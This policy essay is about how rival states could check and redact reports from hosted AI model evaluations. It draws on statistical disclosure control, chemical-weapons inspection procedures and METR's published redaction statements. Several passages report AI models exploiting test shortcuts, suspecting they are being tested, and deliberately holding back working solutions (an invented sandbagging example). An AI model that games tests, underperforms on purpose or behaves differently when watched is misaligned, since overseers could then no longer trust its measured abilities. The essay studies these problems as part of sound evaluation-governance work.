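Published figures on output checking are patchy. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* breaks down the reasons for rejection but gives no overall refusal rate. About 30% of rejections involve counts the researcher failed to round, and about 20% involve small counts the researcher should have removed. Another 45% or so have more to do with paperwork: too little explanation, missing underlying data or the wrong type of file. A good template could presumably prevent many refusals.

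The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports delays for 447 requests made between July 2021 and October 2022. Checkers answered 49% within two days and 91% within seven, though an answer could be a demand for changes. Of 75 reviews that checkers timed, about 55% took less than ten minutes and about 95% less than half an hour, so most of the delay was waiting time. Busy centres can be slower. The UK's Office for National Statistics asked researchers in its *Service updates* to allow at least ten working days because demand was high.

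A host that receives a few scores in an agreed format has no such queue. Two or three working days should be enough to check them, even if a full draft report needs longer.

Much less is known about errors. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, includes a report from a Scottish data centre that tried the checking software on past projects and found it as accurate as a human checker. This comparison reveals little about how often human checkers are wrong. Green and colleagues wrote in 2024 that data services had not agreed on what they should measure beyond response times. Approval by two people does not guarantee that a result is free of leaks.

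### How subtraction reveals one task

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 40 tasks and the host clears the score, 22 successes. A week later the evaluator decides that one task was unfair, drops it and asks to release a corrected score of 21 successes on the remaining 39. Each score is harmless on its own, and both groups are far larger than 10. But anyone with both can calculate

22 − 21 = 1 success on 40 − 39 = 1 task.

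The model completed the missing task. A reader who knows that this task was to break into a particular kind of industrial controller can tell from the two scores that the model did so, which is the sort of fact the host wanted to keep secret.

A subtraction attack can also work within one table. Suppose the 40 tasks fall into four categories of ten, and the host removes one category's score but leaves the other three, which are 6, 5 and 4. A reader can subtract their sum from the total of 22 and get the missing score, 7. The UK Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026) requires researchers to recalculate the total without the missing figure. The report would then give 15 out of 30, which keeps the removed score hidden but is no longer the score on the whole test.

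Rounding is the easiest defence. Rounded to the nearest 5, 22 and 21 both become 20, and 39 tasks become 40, so the two releases are identical. The published count can be wrong by up to two tasks, or 5 percentage points. The evaluator must also calculate percentages from the rounded counts, because a figure of 55% would reveal the original 22. OpenSAFELY's checkers often find percentages calculated from unrounded counts.

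Rounding can fail near a boundary. Suppose the true counts before and after a task is dropped are 23 and 22, which round to the nearest five as 25 and 20. A reader who knows that the evaluator dropped only one task knows that the count fell by at most one, so it must have fallen from 23 to 22. The rounded figures therefore reveal both exact scores and the result of the missing task. Ranges have the same weakness. A range of 20 to 24 covers both 22 and 21, but a fall from 20 to 19 would move the score into a lower range and reveal the same information.

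Random noise avoids these boundaries. *Data visiting governance* lists it with rounding among the ways that research platforms protect their results. The strength of the protection has a precise definition, called differential privacy. Take two sets of test records, A and B, that are the same except for the result of one task. A release method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

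P(M(A) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(B) is in S).

Changing one task's result cannot make any output much more or less likely, and a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. With ε = 1, that change can multiply or divide an output's probability by at most e, about 2.7. A reader who first thought success and failure equally likely could then become at most 2.7 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 73% sure of the result.

For a count, the usual method is to add a random number drawn from the Laplace distribution. The chance that the result is off by more than t tasks is e^(−εt). With ε = 1, a true score of 22 would come out between 19 and 25 about 95% of the time. With ε = 0.1, the 95% margin would grow from 3 tasks to 30, which is useless on a test of 40.

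The protection weakens with each release. The missing task contributes only to the first score, but the other 39 contribute to both, so for them ε rises from 1 to 2, and how certain a reader could be rises from 73% to 88%. The parties would have to agree on a total ε for the whole visit. They would also have to agree on who draws the random number, since a host drawing it alone could pick one that lowers the score. Each side could instead supply a secret number to a program that combines the two.

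The last defence is to keep a record of past releases and compare each new request with it. *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)* describes a research platform that keeps a copy of every exported file. A reviewer could use such a record to enforce a rule in the Department for Education's policy that successive regressions, a common kind of statistical analysis, must not differ by fewer than 10 observations. The same rule would block the score on 39 tasks.

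| Defence | First release | Second release | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 40 | 21 of 39 | Reveals the missing task |
| Rounding to the nearest 5 | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 | Error of up to 2 tasks, and leaks near boundaries |
| Ranges of five scores | 20–24 of 40 | 20–24 of 39 | Exact score unknown, and leaks near boundaries |
| Random noise with ε = 1 | Perhaps 24 of 40 | Perhaps 20 of 39 | Error usually up to 3 tasks, and weaker protection with each release |
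| Record of past releases | 22 of 40 | Refused | First score exact, but no corrected score |

A complete check is impossible in theory, because someone can always combine a later release with an earlier one. Even checking against past releases soon becomes laborious because, as Green and colleagues explain, the work of comparing releases in pairs grows with the square of their number. A hundred earlier releases make 4,950 pairs, but a single visit to an AI host might produce only ten releases, or 45 pairs, which a checker could manage without software. The program that Preen and colleagues describe does not yet compare tables, because centres' rules for such comparisons are often unclear and because it tests each result as the researcher produces it. Comparing results afterwards would require much more information from the researcher. The record of earlier releases should also include scores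 for the same model that the host or other evaluators have published.

For a hosted evaluation, the best choice is probably an exact first score and a record that blocks near-duplicates. If the evaluator later finds a faulty task, the report can state that the correction does not change the conclusion. Where the host insists on less precision, rounding costs less than it seems to. If the 40 tasks are a sample of a wider class, the score of 55% already has a standard deviation of

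√(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 40) ≈ 7.9 percentage points

from chance alone, which is more than the largest rounding error.

### When the checker has a stake

An AI host has a stake in the finding, unlike a statistics checker, whose job is to protect third parties. The host can refuse a score it would rather hide and give a respectable reason, such as that the score covers too small a group or that someone could subtract it from another score to work out a withheld result.

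Statistical offices have faced a milder form of this problem. Green and colleagues noted in 2024 that government departments can be sensitive about results, and that some data owners ask to see findings before a centre releases them. They advise the centre to establish whether the owner can refuse the release or only comment on it, and whether the owner is checking for breaches of confidentiality or for "concerning findings".

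The Department for Education's policy sets different publication rules for different datasets. Researchers who use a dataset that links its records with those of the Ministry of Justice must show both departments their publications ten working days in advance, but may publish their findings "without interference" as long as they respect the agreement and the law. For most of its other data, researchers need consent before they publish, unless the original agreement already covers the publication. The advance-notice rule is a much better model for a hosted evaluation.

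It would be safer still if the host approved each table before testing starts, when it shows only the categories and the number of tasks in each. This is possible because the check for subtraction depends on which tasks are in each group, not on how the model performed. After testing, an agreed program could fill in the scores and apply the few checks that depend on them, such as the one for 0 or 40 out of 40. As with other kinds of pre-clearance, the host would have to object before it knew the results.

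### The context a score needs

Even if the host clears a score of "22 of 40", the evaluator's government cannot tell what it means without knowing how the evaluator got it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) sets out the details that a report on a leading model should include. One is the harness, the software that gives a model prompts, tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. The last column of the table shows what a host might object to.

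| What the report should give | Why the score needs it | What a host may want to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | The score may estimate the most a model can do, compare models or test safeguards | Very little |
| The tasks | Readers need to know which skill the test measured | Very little, though the evaluator may want to keep the tasks secret |
| The system: model version, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | A different setup can produce a different score | Details of unreleased versions and safeguards |
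| The budget: tokens, attempts, time and cost | A larger budget may raise the score | Speed and cost, which give clues to the model's size |
| The effort to draw out ability | A weak attempt understates what the model can do | Its own harness and its advice on getting the best performance |
| The validity checks | Cheating, refusals, faulty tasks, leaked answers and deliberate underperformance all distort scores | Reasoning text and embarrassing behaviour |

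OpenAI made these details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" and did not say which of them a report could do without. A host that interprets this exception broadly could remove nearly everything in the table. OpenAI is often the host, so it has an interest in keeping the exception broad.

When the British AI Security Institute raised the token budget in one hacking test from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. A score at the lower budget would have been accurate but badly misleading as an estimate of what the model could do. If the host objects to publishing exact budgets, evaluators can give a broad range and say whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. This reveals almost nothing about how the model works, but a host might still resist it, because a rising score means the model is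 probably more capable than its score suggests.

Validity checks can change a result just as much. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and when those weren't counted, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a high score might lead to restrictions on it. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test, so reporting only the answers would have been too reassuring.

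The same problem could affect the 22 successes. Suppose the model got 4 of them by finding the answers in a file it should not have seen, and 5 of its 18 failures were refusals. It then completed 18 of the 40 tasks without the file. If it could also have done the 4 on which it cheated and the 5 it refused, it could do 27. The score is therefore consistent with a true ability anywhere from 45% to 67.5%, a much wider range than the 5 points lost by rounding.

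An evaluator with little bargaining power should therefore give up precision before context. It should also make sure that rules borrowed from statistics do not remove the context by accident. For example, a checker who applied the usual minimum of 10 to every number in the report would delete the counts of 4 and 5.

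## Reviewing the draft report at the end of the visit

Once two states have agreed who decides what, someone still has to review the evaluator's draft line by line. The most developed procedure for this between states comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors work for the OPCW and make two kinds of visit. On a routine inspection, they check a site that a government has declared, usually a chemical plant. On a challenge inspection, they go to any site, declared or not, where another state suspects a breach, and the host may get only 12 hours' notice.

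### Agreeing on the spot what inspectors may see

A host can protect many of its secrets by limiting what inspectors see before they draft their report. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, a state may take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect confidentiality, as long as it still demonstrates that it is obeying the treaty. During a challenge inspection, the host and the inspectors negotiate these limits on site, a process the treaty calls managed access.

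The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives examples of how a host may limit inspectors' access. The host may take sensitive papers out of offices, cover equipment, log off computers, restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, or admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. But it must allow as much access as it can, and it may not use these limits to hide a breach. If it covers an object, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the object is unrelated to the accusation, for instance by lifting part of the cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway.

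An AI agreement should include the same duty to offer an alternative. A host that refuses to hand over its training records could let one evaluator read them without taking notes, or could search them for agreed keywords while the evaluator watches.

Random selection, another form of managed access, is easy to misuse. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reported on a workshop where 28 experts worked through a hypothetical inspection. The host let inspectors enter 5 of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. If only one room had held the banned work, the inspectors would have had a two-in-three chance of missing it. Some of the experts thought the method was wrong for a laboratory, and the group concluded that it works best for similar spaces with the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers.

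Test transcripts are more like bunkers than laboratories. Suppose a model tried to deceive the evaluator in 20 of 1,000 test runs, and the host lets the evaluator read 100 transcripts chosen at random. The chance of missing all 20 is about

0.9^20 ≈ 12%.

If the model tried only once, the evaluator would miss the attempt 90% of the time. Random selection is therefore a reasonable compromise for finding common behaviour but a poor one for rare behaviour.

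Hosts that ask for too many limits may make inspectors suspicious. The UK government's guide for businesses, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, warns that routine use of managed access will make inspectors suspect a breach and ask for more information. Tucker's experts agreed that inspectors distrust limits that seem excessive. They also noted that managed access offers inspectors little or no benefit, although the host can use a particular technique only if the team accepts it.

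### What stays locked up at the site

Inspectors often need to read a document without keeping it. Under the OPCW (2017) confidentiality policy, photographs, plans and other papers that matter only for inspecting one facility may stay locked up there. The report template in the British guide has a column for recording whether a document left the site or stayed in a container that both sides had sealed.

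The policy also covers less obvious ways that information can leave a site. Dust on a boot can reveal what a plant makes, so inspectors may have to change their clothes, clean their equipment or leave parts of it behind. Anything the host regards as confidential may leave only if the host consents or has received a copy.

Another rule in the policy keeps this from being a full veto. If the inspectors still maintain after full consultation that information is relevant to compliance, the host may not object to its inclusion in the preliminary findings. Together, the two rules presumably mean that inspectors can take a finding off site even when the document behind it stays. The same division would suit an AI evaluation, where the transcripts are usually more sensitive than the conclusions.

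The host chooses one of three secrecy levels for its information. The level determines how carefully the OPCW must guard the information, but the host can't use it to block a distribution that the treaty requires. Authors may also mark each paragraph with its own level, which makes it easier to share the less sensitive paragraphs with more readers. An AI evaluator could mark paragraphs the same way to prepare a full report for a government and a short public statement from one draft.

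### How a routine report reaches its final form

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectors meet the host within 24 hours of finishing a routine inspection to go through their preliminary findings. They provide these in writing, in a standard format, with copies of the written information they want to take away and a list of any samples. The team leader signs the document, and the host's representative countersigns it only to confirm having taken notice of its contents, so a host can sign findings it thinks are wrong.

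The inspectors complete their final report within 10 days. It may contain only facts relevant to compliance and an account of how well the host cooperated, though an inspector who disagrees may attach a separate observation. The host receives the report immediately and can comment in writing. The inspectors attach the comments as an annex, and the report must reach the OPCW's Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. The procedure is much the same in India, where the National Authority for the CWC reviews the preliminary findings with the plant's staff and later receives the final report for comment.

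Annexing the host's comments to the report is a good way to handle a disagreement about facts, because readers can see both versions and the inspectors don't have to change theirs. It doesn't protect a secret, which would still be in the main text.

The host may object that a question to its staff is irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the inspectors put the question in writing. If the host still refuses to allow an answer, the inspectors may record the refusal and any explanation in the report's section on cooperation.

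### Who decides in a challenge inspection

Challenge inspections are more likely to uncover military secrets, and for these the treaty also lets the host review a draft of the final report, which it receives within 20 days of the inspection. The host may identify confidential information "not related to chemical weapons" that it thinks should not circulate outside the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, and may propose changes. The Secretariat must consider the changes and, "using its own discretion", adopt them "wherever possible".

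The Secretariat therefore decides, and the host has no veto. By contrast, OpenAI's published contract terms require testers to get the company's written approval. The host's right covers only who outside the Secretariat may read information unrelated to chemical weapons. Tucker's experts described a similar arrangement for the preliminary report, which the inspectors write earlier, within 72 hours. The host may comment on it, and the inspectors might adopt small factual corrections but don't have to accept any of the host's changes.

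| | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the visit | The OPCW selects a declared site | Another state suspects a breach |
| First written findings | Host sees them within 24 hours of the end | Report to the Director-General within 72 hours of the team's return |
| Next version the host sees | Final report, prepared within 10 days | Draft final report, within 20 days |
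| What the host may do | Add written comments | Identify unrelated secrets and propose changes |
| Who decides on the text | The inspectors | The Technical Secretariat |
| Deadline for the final report | 30 days | 30 days |

The general rules also apply to challenge inspections unless the special rules differ, so a host can expect to discuss the preliminary findings before the team leaves. The host needs that discussion because its formal right to identify secrets comes only with the draft final report. The accusing state may have read the preliminary report more than two weeks earlier, since the Director-General promptly sends it to the host, the accusing state and the OPCW's Executive Council. An observer from the accusing state may also travel with the team, which has to keep the observer informed of its findings.

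A state that hosts a rival's evaluators would insist on reviewing the first document before it leaves the site, because later redactions cannot remove what the rival's government has already learned from it.

Nobody knows how well the Secretariat's discretion would work in a real dispute. According to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no state had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, and none has been publicly reported since the update. Several countries have held practice inspections, but a friendly exercise cannot show how a host would behave if it had broken the treaty. Tucker mentioned fear of a retaliatory inspection as one thing a state might weigh before making a request. The routine procedure has been used much more often, with about ten inspections a year in Britain alone, but mostly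 at sites with less to hide.

Hosted AI evaluations also lack a neutral body like the OPCW's Technical Secretariat. In an OPCW challenge inspection, no national of the accusing or the inspected state may serve on the team, and the detailed evidence stays in a protected appendix at the OPCW. A host can accept inspectors' discretion more easily when they do not work for its rival.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is closer in this respect, because American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites directly. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, noted that these inspectors needed permission from their own government, but not from the host, to disclose what they learned. However, the host operated the measuring devices, and inspectors could not enter missile factories, although they could continuously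 monitor the gates. The two countries could do without a release review partly because they had kept inspectors away from so much. AI evaluators need to see more, so a host has a stronger case for reading their report.

### What escorts do in practice

Government officials accompany the OPCW's inspectors throughout a visit. The British team usually consists of two officials and a technical adviser from the Porton Down defence laboratory, according to the government's guide. The team checks the inspectors' equipment on arrival, arranges for the plant's staff to answer questions, and helps the company with managed access.

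At the end of the visit, the escorts and the plant's staff read the draft findings, discuss any errors or sensitive business information with the inspectors, and suggest amendments. Each side keeps a signed copy. The escorts then make sure the inspectors' hard drives are blank and no document leaves without the plant's consent. Back in The Hague, the team leader may still change the report after discussing it with supervisors, so the guide advises officials and the company to compare the final version with the one they saw. They seldom suggest further amendments at this stage.

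American practice is similar, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* puts more responsibility on the company, which has to identify its own secrets. The government's host team will not protect business information that nobody has pointed out. The handbook recommends removing unrelated material from records before inspectors see them and planning routes that avoid sensitive areas. The host team checks the draft findings for accuracy and suggests changes to the team leader.

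British escorts have to protect the company and satisfy the inspectors' legitimate requests, because the government suffers if the visit goes badly. When a plant withholds records or access that inspectors need, they can record an "uncertainty", which suggests to every treaty member that Britain may be in breach. The company may also face prosecution. For the same reason, a government official should lead the host's side in an AI review, with the company's engineers as advisers. The engineers know which details are secret but have little reason to care how a heavily cut report will look abroad.

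A 1998 law in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* also lets the President deny a request to inspect any American facility after determining that the inspection may threaten national security. The treaty lets a host limit access on national security grounds, but according to the British guide for companies, member states cannot refuse an inspection. An American refusal could therefore break the treaty even if U.S. law allows it.

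Negotiators of an AI agreement should expect both states to keep a similar power, whatever the agreement says. Attaching a duty to that power would be more realistic than trying to remove it. Under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, Greco writes, a state could refuse a challenge inspection but then had to give all reasonable assurance that the area held none of the weapons the treaty limited.

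The American law also requires the President to report to Congress each year on who claims to have lost trade secrets through inspections. A similar record for AI visits would help both governments judge whether hosts ask for more secrecy than they need.

### Going through an AI evaluator's draft

The chemical inspectors' procedure needs some changes for use between rivals, because they will probably let the host decide whether an agreed secret may leave. The deadlines, the written comments and the limited meaning of a signature can stay. The timetable below fits these steps into the 20 working days suggested earlier for the host's review.

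| Working days | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | Both sides | Freeze the draft |
| 1–10 | Host | Lists corrections and proposed cuts separately |
| 11–15 | Evaluator | Answers each one and writes any substitute wording |
| 16–20 | Host | Makes its final decisions on the cuts |
| By day 20 | Both sides | Build and test a clean file, then release it |

To freeze the draft, the evaluator numbers its paragraphs and both sides record the file's hash, or fingerprint. This prevents the host from disputing what the original contained and the evaluator from adding a passage the host has not reviewed. The report templates in OPCW (2015) use a simpler safeguard, a space for the team leader's initials.

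The host next goes through the draft and makes one list of corrections and another of cuts. For each correction, the host identifies the mistake and provides evidence. The evaluator decides whether to accept the correction. If the evaluator rejects it, the host's comment goes into an annex. For each cut, the host marks the exact words, cites the agreed entry that covers them and explains how they would reveal the secret.

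The lists must be separate because different people make the final decision on each. If the lists were combined, a host could claim that an unwelcome figure is inaccurate and ask the evaluator to delete it. If the figure is wrong, the evaluator should correct it rather than delete it.

The host should suggest a replacement for every cut it proposes, such as a range for an exact number or a paraphrase for a quotation. The evaluator writes the final wording, and the host checks only that it does not reveal the secret. The evaluator can also propose a narrower cut or object to the cut entirely. If the host insists, the evaluator can still say in a published statement whether the cut mattered.

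Some of this work can happen earlier. The organisers of British practice inspections learned to hold meetings twice a day to discuss problems. A host and an evaluator could use such meetings to agree on how to describe the computers or the model's tools. The evaluator should not discuss results in these meetings, because a host that learns of a bad result halfway through the visit might start to restrict the remaining tests.

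### A fair cut and an unfair one

Suppose the evaluator's draft contains this invented paragraph:

> We tested version K4 with its safeguards off. It completed 24 of 60 hacking tasks. In 9 of its 36 failures, its reasoning text showed that it had found a working solution and decided not to use it. Staff told us that this behaviour began when they introduced a training method in which a larger model grades each step of the reasoning. The score therefore understates what the model can do.

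The host objects to the description of the training method, which is on the agreed list. After a fair cut, the paragraph reads:

> We tested version K4 with its safeguards off. It completed 24 of 60 hacking tasks. In 9 of its 36 failures, its reasoning text showed that it had found a working solution and decided not to use it, so the score understates what the model can do. Staff told us that the model began holding back solutions when they introduced a new training method (details removed: training methods).

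The evaluator's government loses a clue to why the model held back, but it still learns that the model did so, how often, and roughly when the behaviour began. Now suppose the host argues that reasoning text is also on the list, and that the last sentence has to go because it depends on the removed material:

> We tested version K4 with its safeguards off. It completed 24 of 60 hacking tasks. (Three sentences removed: reasoning text and training methods.)

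Every remaining word is true, but a reader would now conclude that the model can do 40% of the tasks. The original implies that it could have done at least 33 of the 60, or 55%. If the two governments had agreed to worry about any model above 50%, the cut would have made this one appear to fall below that threshold.

The evaluator should refuse to remove the last sentence, which states that the score is too low, because the host has no right to remove conclusions. But that sentence doesn't show how far off the score is, so the evaluator could replace the sentence about reasoning text with "In 9 of its 36 failures, we found strong evidence that the model could have completed the task". This reveals none of the reasoning text, so a host that still objects is probably trying to protect the score.

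People who know the original draft well will find it hard to notice where cuts have changed its meaning. One member of the evaluator's team should therefore read the cut version without having seen the original, and write down what it seems to show. If that differs from what the authors meant, they need to change the wording or challenge the cut.

### Black boxes that hid nothing

A fair redaction can still fail if it is done badly. In March 2005, American soldiers at a checkpoint in Baghdad killed Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer who was taking a freed hostage to the airport. The American military published its report on the shooting as a PDF, with black boxes over the secret passages. Readers in Italy found that they could copy the text under the boxes into another document, revealing soldiers' names and details of how the checkpoints worked.

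A PDF file can store the words and the box covering them as separate objects, so the words stay in the file after the box is drawn. Redacting a printed page by hand avoids this problem, but the words may still be legible when the page is scanned. In June 2023, Sony supplied a document for an American court case over Microsoft's purchase of a games company, with the confidential figures covered in marker pen. Reporters could still read on the scanned copy that one of Sony's games, *The Last of Us Part II*, had cost about $220 million to develop.

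The safe method is to delete the words, then make a new file from the remaining text, preferably from plain text in a fixed format. Charts should be redrawn from the approved numbers, because a chart pasted from a spreadsheet can contain the whole spreadsheet. The markers for gaps should all be the same length, since the width of a black bar can show whether a missing number has two digits or five.

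Both sides should then try to recover what they removed. They can copy all the text into a blank document, search it for every deleted phrase, and look through the file's comments, earlier versions and hidden properties. The host has more reason to be thorough, but the evaluator also benefits, because a host that suffers a leak will demand much heavier cuts next time.

The evaluator, by contrast, worries that the host might change something while making the file. Each difference between the frozen draft and the clean version should match an accepted correction or a listed cut. A program can find the differences in seconds, but it would run on the host's computer. Two people could instead compare printed copies by reading aloud. A 50-page report has about 25,000 words, so at 150 words a minute this would take just under three hours.

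When both sides are satisfied, they sign two copies. The host's signature again means only that the host has seen the text. The evaluator writes the hash of the clean file on paper (64 characters in a common format) and takes it home. Officials there can calculate the hash of the file they receive and confirm that nobody replaced it on the way. The host may erase the evaluator's drives, as British escorts do, but only after both sides have sealed the full draft and its supporting records at the site.

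## Recording and contesting redactions

If the hash matches, officials know they have the file that left the secure site, but they cannot tell whether the missing passages would have changed their minds. Someone who has read both versions has to tell them, usually in a redaction statement, where the evaluator says publicly whether the removed material mattered to its conclusions. METR has published such statements about several companies since 2025, on terms that varied considerably.

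### The GPT-5 report and its successors

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, after OpenAI had reviewed the text. Sato, a METR employee, listed the cuts in a reply to a reader on LessWrong, an internet forum. METR had removed details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning text, and some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

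Readers can probably do without the longer extracts, but the checklist is more important. In such a checklist, the company confirms the evaluator's assumptions, for example that nobody trained the model in a way that would hide its abilities. An evasive answer would make the test results much less reliable, and a reader who can't see the answers has only METR's word that they were satisfactory.

METR handled this better in November 2025, when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It published a table that listed five assumptions next to summaries of what OpenAI had told it. For example, OpenAI said it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results. METR judged the summaries accurate but had not verified OpenAI's statements.

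For one assumption, the table disclosed only that OpenAI had shared confidential information. METR had forecast that, within six months, OpenAI's models would still fail more than half the time at tasks that take a human expert over 20 hours. The forecast allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally for 60 days before release. METR explained that it had chosen the 60-day figure before OpenAI told it anything, and that the confidential information later made it more confident in the 20-hour limit. Readers therefore know that the hidden evidence supports the limit, but not what the evidence is. An evaluator can often disclose that much without revealing the confidential information itself.

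OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. In a footnote, METR said there was an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential material, and that METR had changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR (2026) repeated the warning almost word for word in June, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on the same terms.

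A footnote like this is useful because it separates what the company did from what it could have done. It shows that OpenAI left the conclusions alone in these two reports, but not whether it would have done so if METR had found something alarming.

### When the evaluator can compare both texts

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models might sabotage human work and so contribute to a catastrophe. It planned to redact parts of the public version, and it asked METR to read both versions and comment publicly on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed and how much, whether its published reasons were sound, whether the redactions struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of them were relevant to METR's disagreements with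 the report.

The cuts were fairly small and concerned how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how successive models differ, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers could be reasonably sure that the rest of the text was intact.

METR then named the only two redactions that mattered to its assessment. One was an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model. The other was a set of details about how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold both but recommended summarising them, and the published report then disclosed that METR had received them. This is far more informative than a general assurance, because readers can see that the claim that the findings also apply to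 Opus 4.1 rests partly on hidden evidence, and can trust it a little less than the others.

METR still had gaps in its knowledge after reading the full text. It could not directly verify the computing estimate. Anthropic had at first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could have made that reasoning less honest. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview when it published. To vouch for removed evidence, evaluators therefore need the right to question the people who produced it.

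The next review in the series, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), assessed the redactions individually. Anthropic gave two grounds for redacting text from its report on Claude Opus 4.6: the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or its commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. METR counted five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. Four footnotes cited intellectual property, but METR noted that one of those passages contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. The fifth cited public safety, and METR would have added operational security. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

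These corrections are small, but nobody who had seen only the public version could have made them. METR also disclosed that it had reworded one of its minor criticisms because the original revealed too much about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor. It added that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

### Publishing the review before and after

A host can remove a criticism without redacting anything by correcting the mistake the evaluator complained about. This is usually good, but if the evaluator publishes only its final text, readers never learn of the mistake.

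METR sent Anthropic a draft review of the Opus 4.6 report on 25 February, and Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR's review of the revised report dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommended the earlier one, because that one assessed the report as METR first received it.

METR did the same in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had written that none of them believed the model met the company's threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but one had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR called this a significant problem with how Anthropic presented the evidence. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section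 in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found no problem with the presentation, because METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence. The updated review still includes the complaint in an appendix on the differences between the two versions.

Anthropic made no redactions to either version of the May review, although it could have vetoed both. However, the argument under review depended heavily on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had only summarised, and METR did not assess whether it was right to leave the details out. Because a redaction is a cut from an existing text, evidence that the host never included leaves no mark or footnote to check. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had a similar reservation about the company's next report, in August 2026, finding it moderately reassuring provided Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst information.

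In a hosted evaluation, the evaluator should write the frozen draft as if the host would not review it, and include everything a reader would need. Leaving out a passage because the host would object to it is also a redaction, but no log will record it.

### The pilot with four companies

METR's most independent arrangement of this period was a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risks from AI agents the companies use internally. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. The executive summary of METR's report describes the procedure.

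Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text, and answered questions on topics such as how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which the company reviewed to approve the non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a single public report on all four companies, based on the approved facts, public evidence and its own tests. The companies had a week's notice but no right to approve the text. During that week, METR made minor edits when their comments corrected an error or added information.

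The private report let the companies exercise their control over facts before METR wrote its public argument, so they could not cut a sentence because of the conclusion it supported. An agreement between states could use the same order, with the host clearing a list of facts before the evaluator writes a report using only those facts. The host would still want to read the finished report, since harmless facts can combine to reveal a secret, but it would have much less to dispute.

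METR addressed the redactions for all four companies in one sentence, stating that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

### The weaknesses METR named

METR was open about why it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company could leave without any announcement until it approved non-public facts for the report. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers would not know if a fifth had joined and then left after reading an unflattering private report.

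Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public fact about themselves. METR mentioned a cut only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. It acknowledged that companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it neither noted these cuts nor qualified its statement because of them. (Anonymity would be worth little to a host state, which would be the only subject of the report.)

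METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for these assessments, but it relies on the companies for access to their models.

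A state's evaluators would feel the same pressure if they hoped to be invited back. Their government could relieve it by having someone else contest the redactions, such as an official who has no part in arranging the next visit.

The pilot also did not set a new standard for METR's other work, since OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation came after it, in June.

### Writing a statement the host cannot object to

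A host may worry that the redaction statement will itself reveal something. If an evaluator writes that the removed pages would have alarmed any reader, it has half disclosed what they contain. The two governments can avoid this by agreeing on a few standard sentences before the visit, from which the evaluator picks the one that fits best:

- The removed material makes no difference to our conclusions.
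- Our conclusions depend on removed material, so the published evidence does not fully support them.
- The removals make the model look safer or less capable than the full evidence does.
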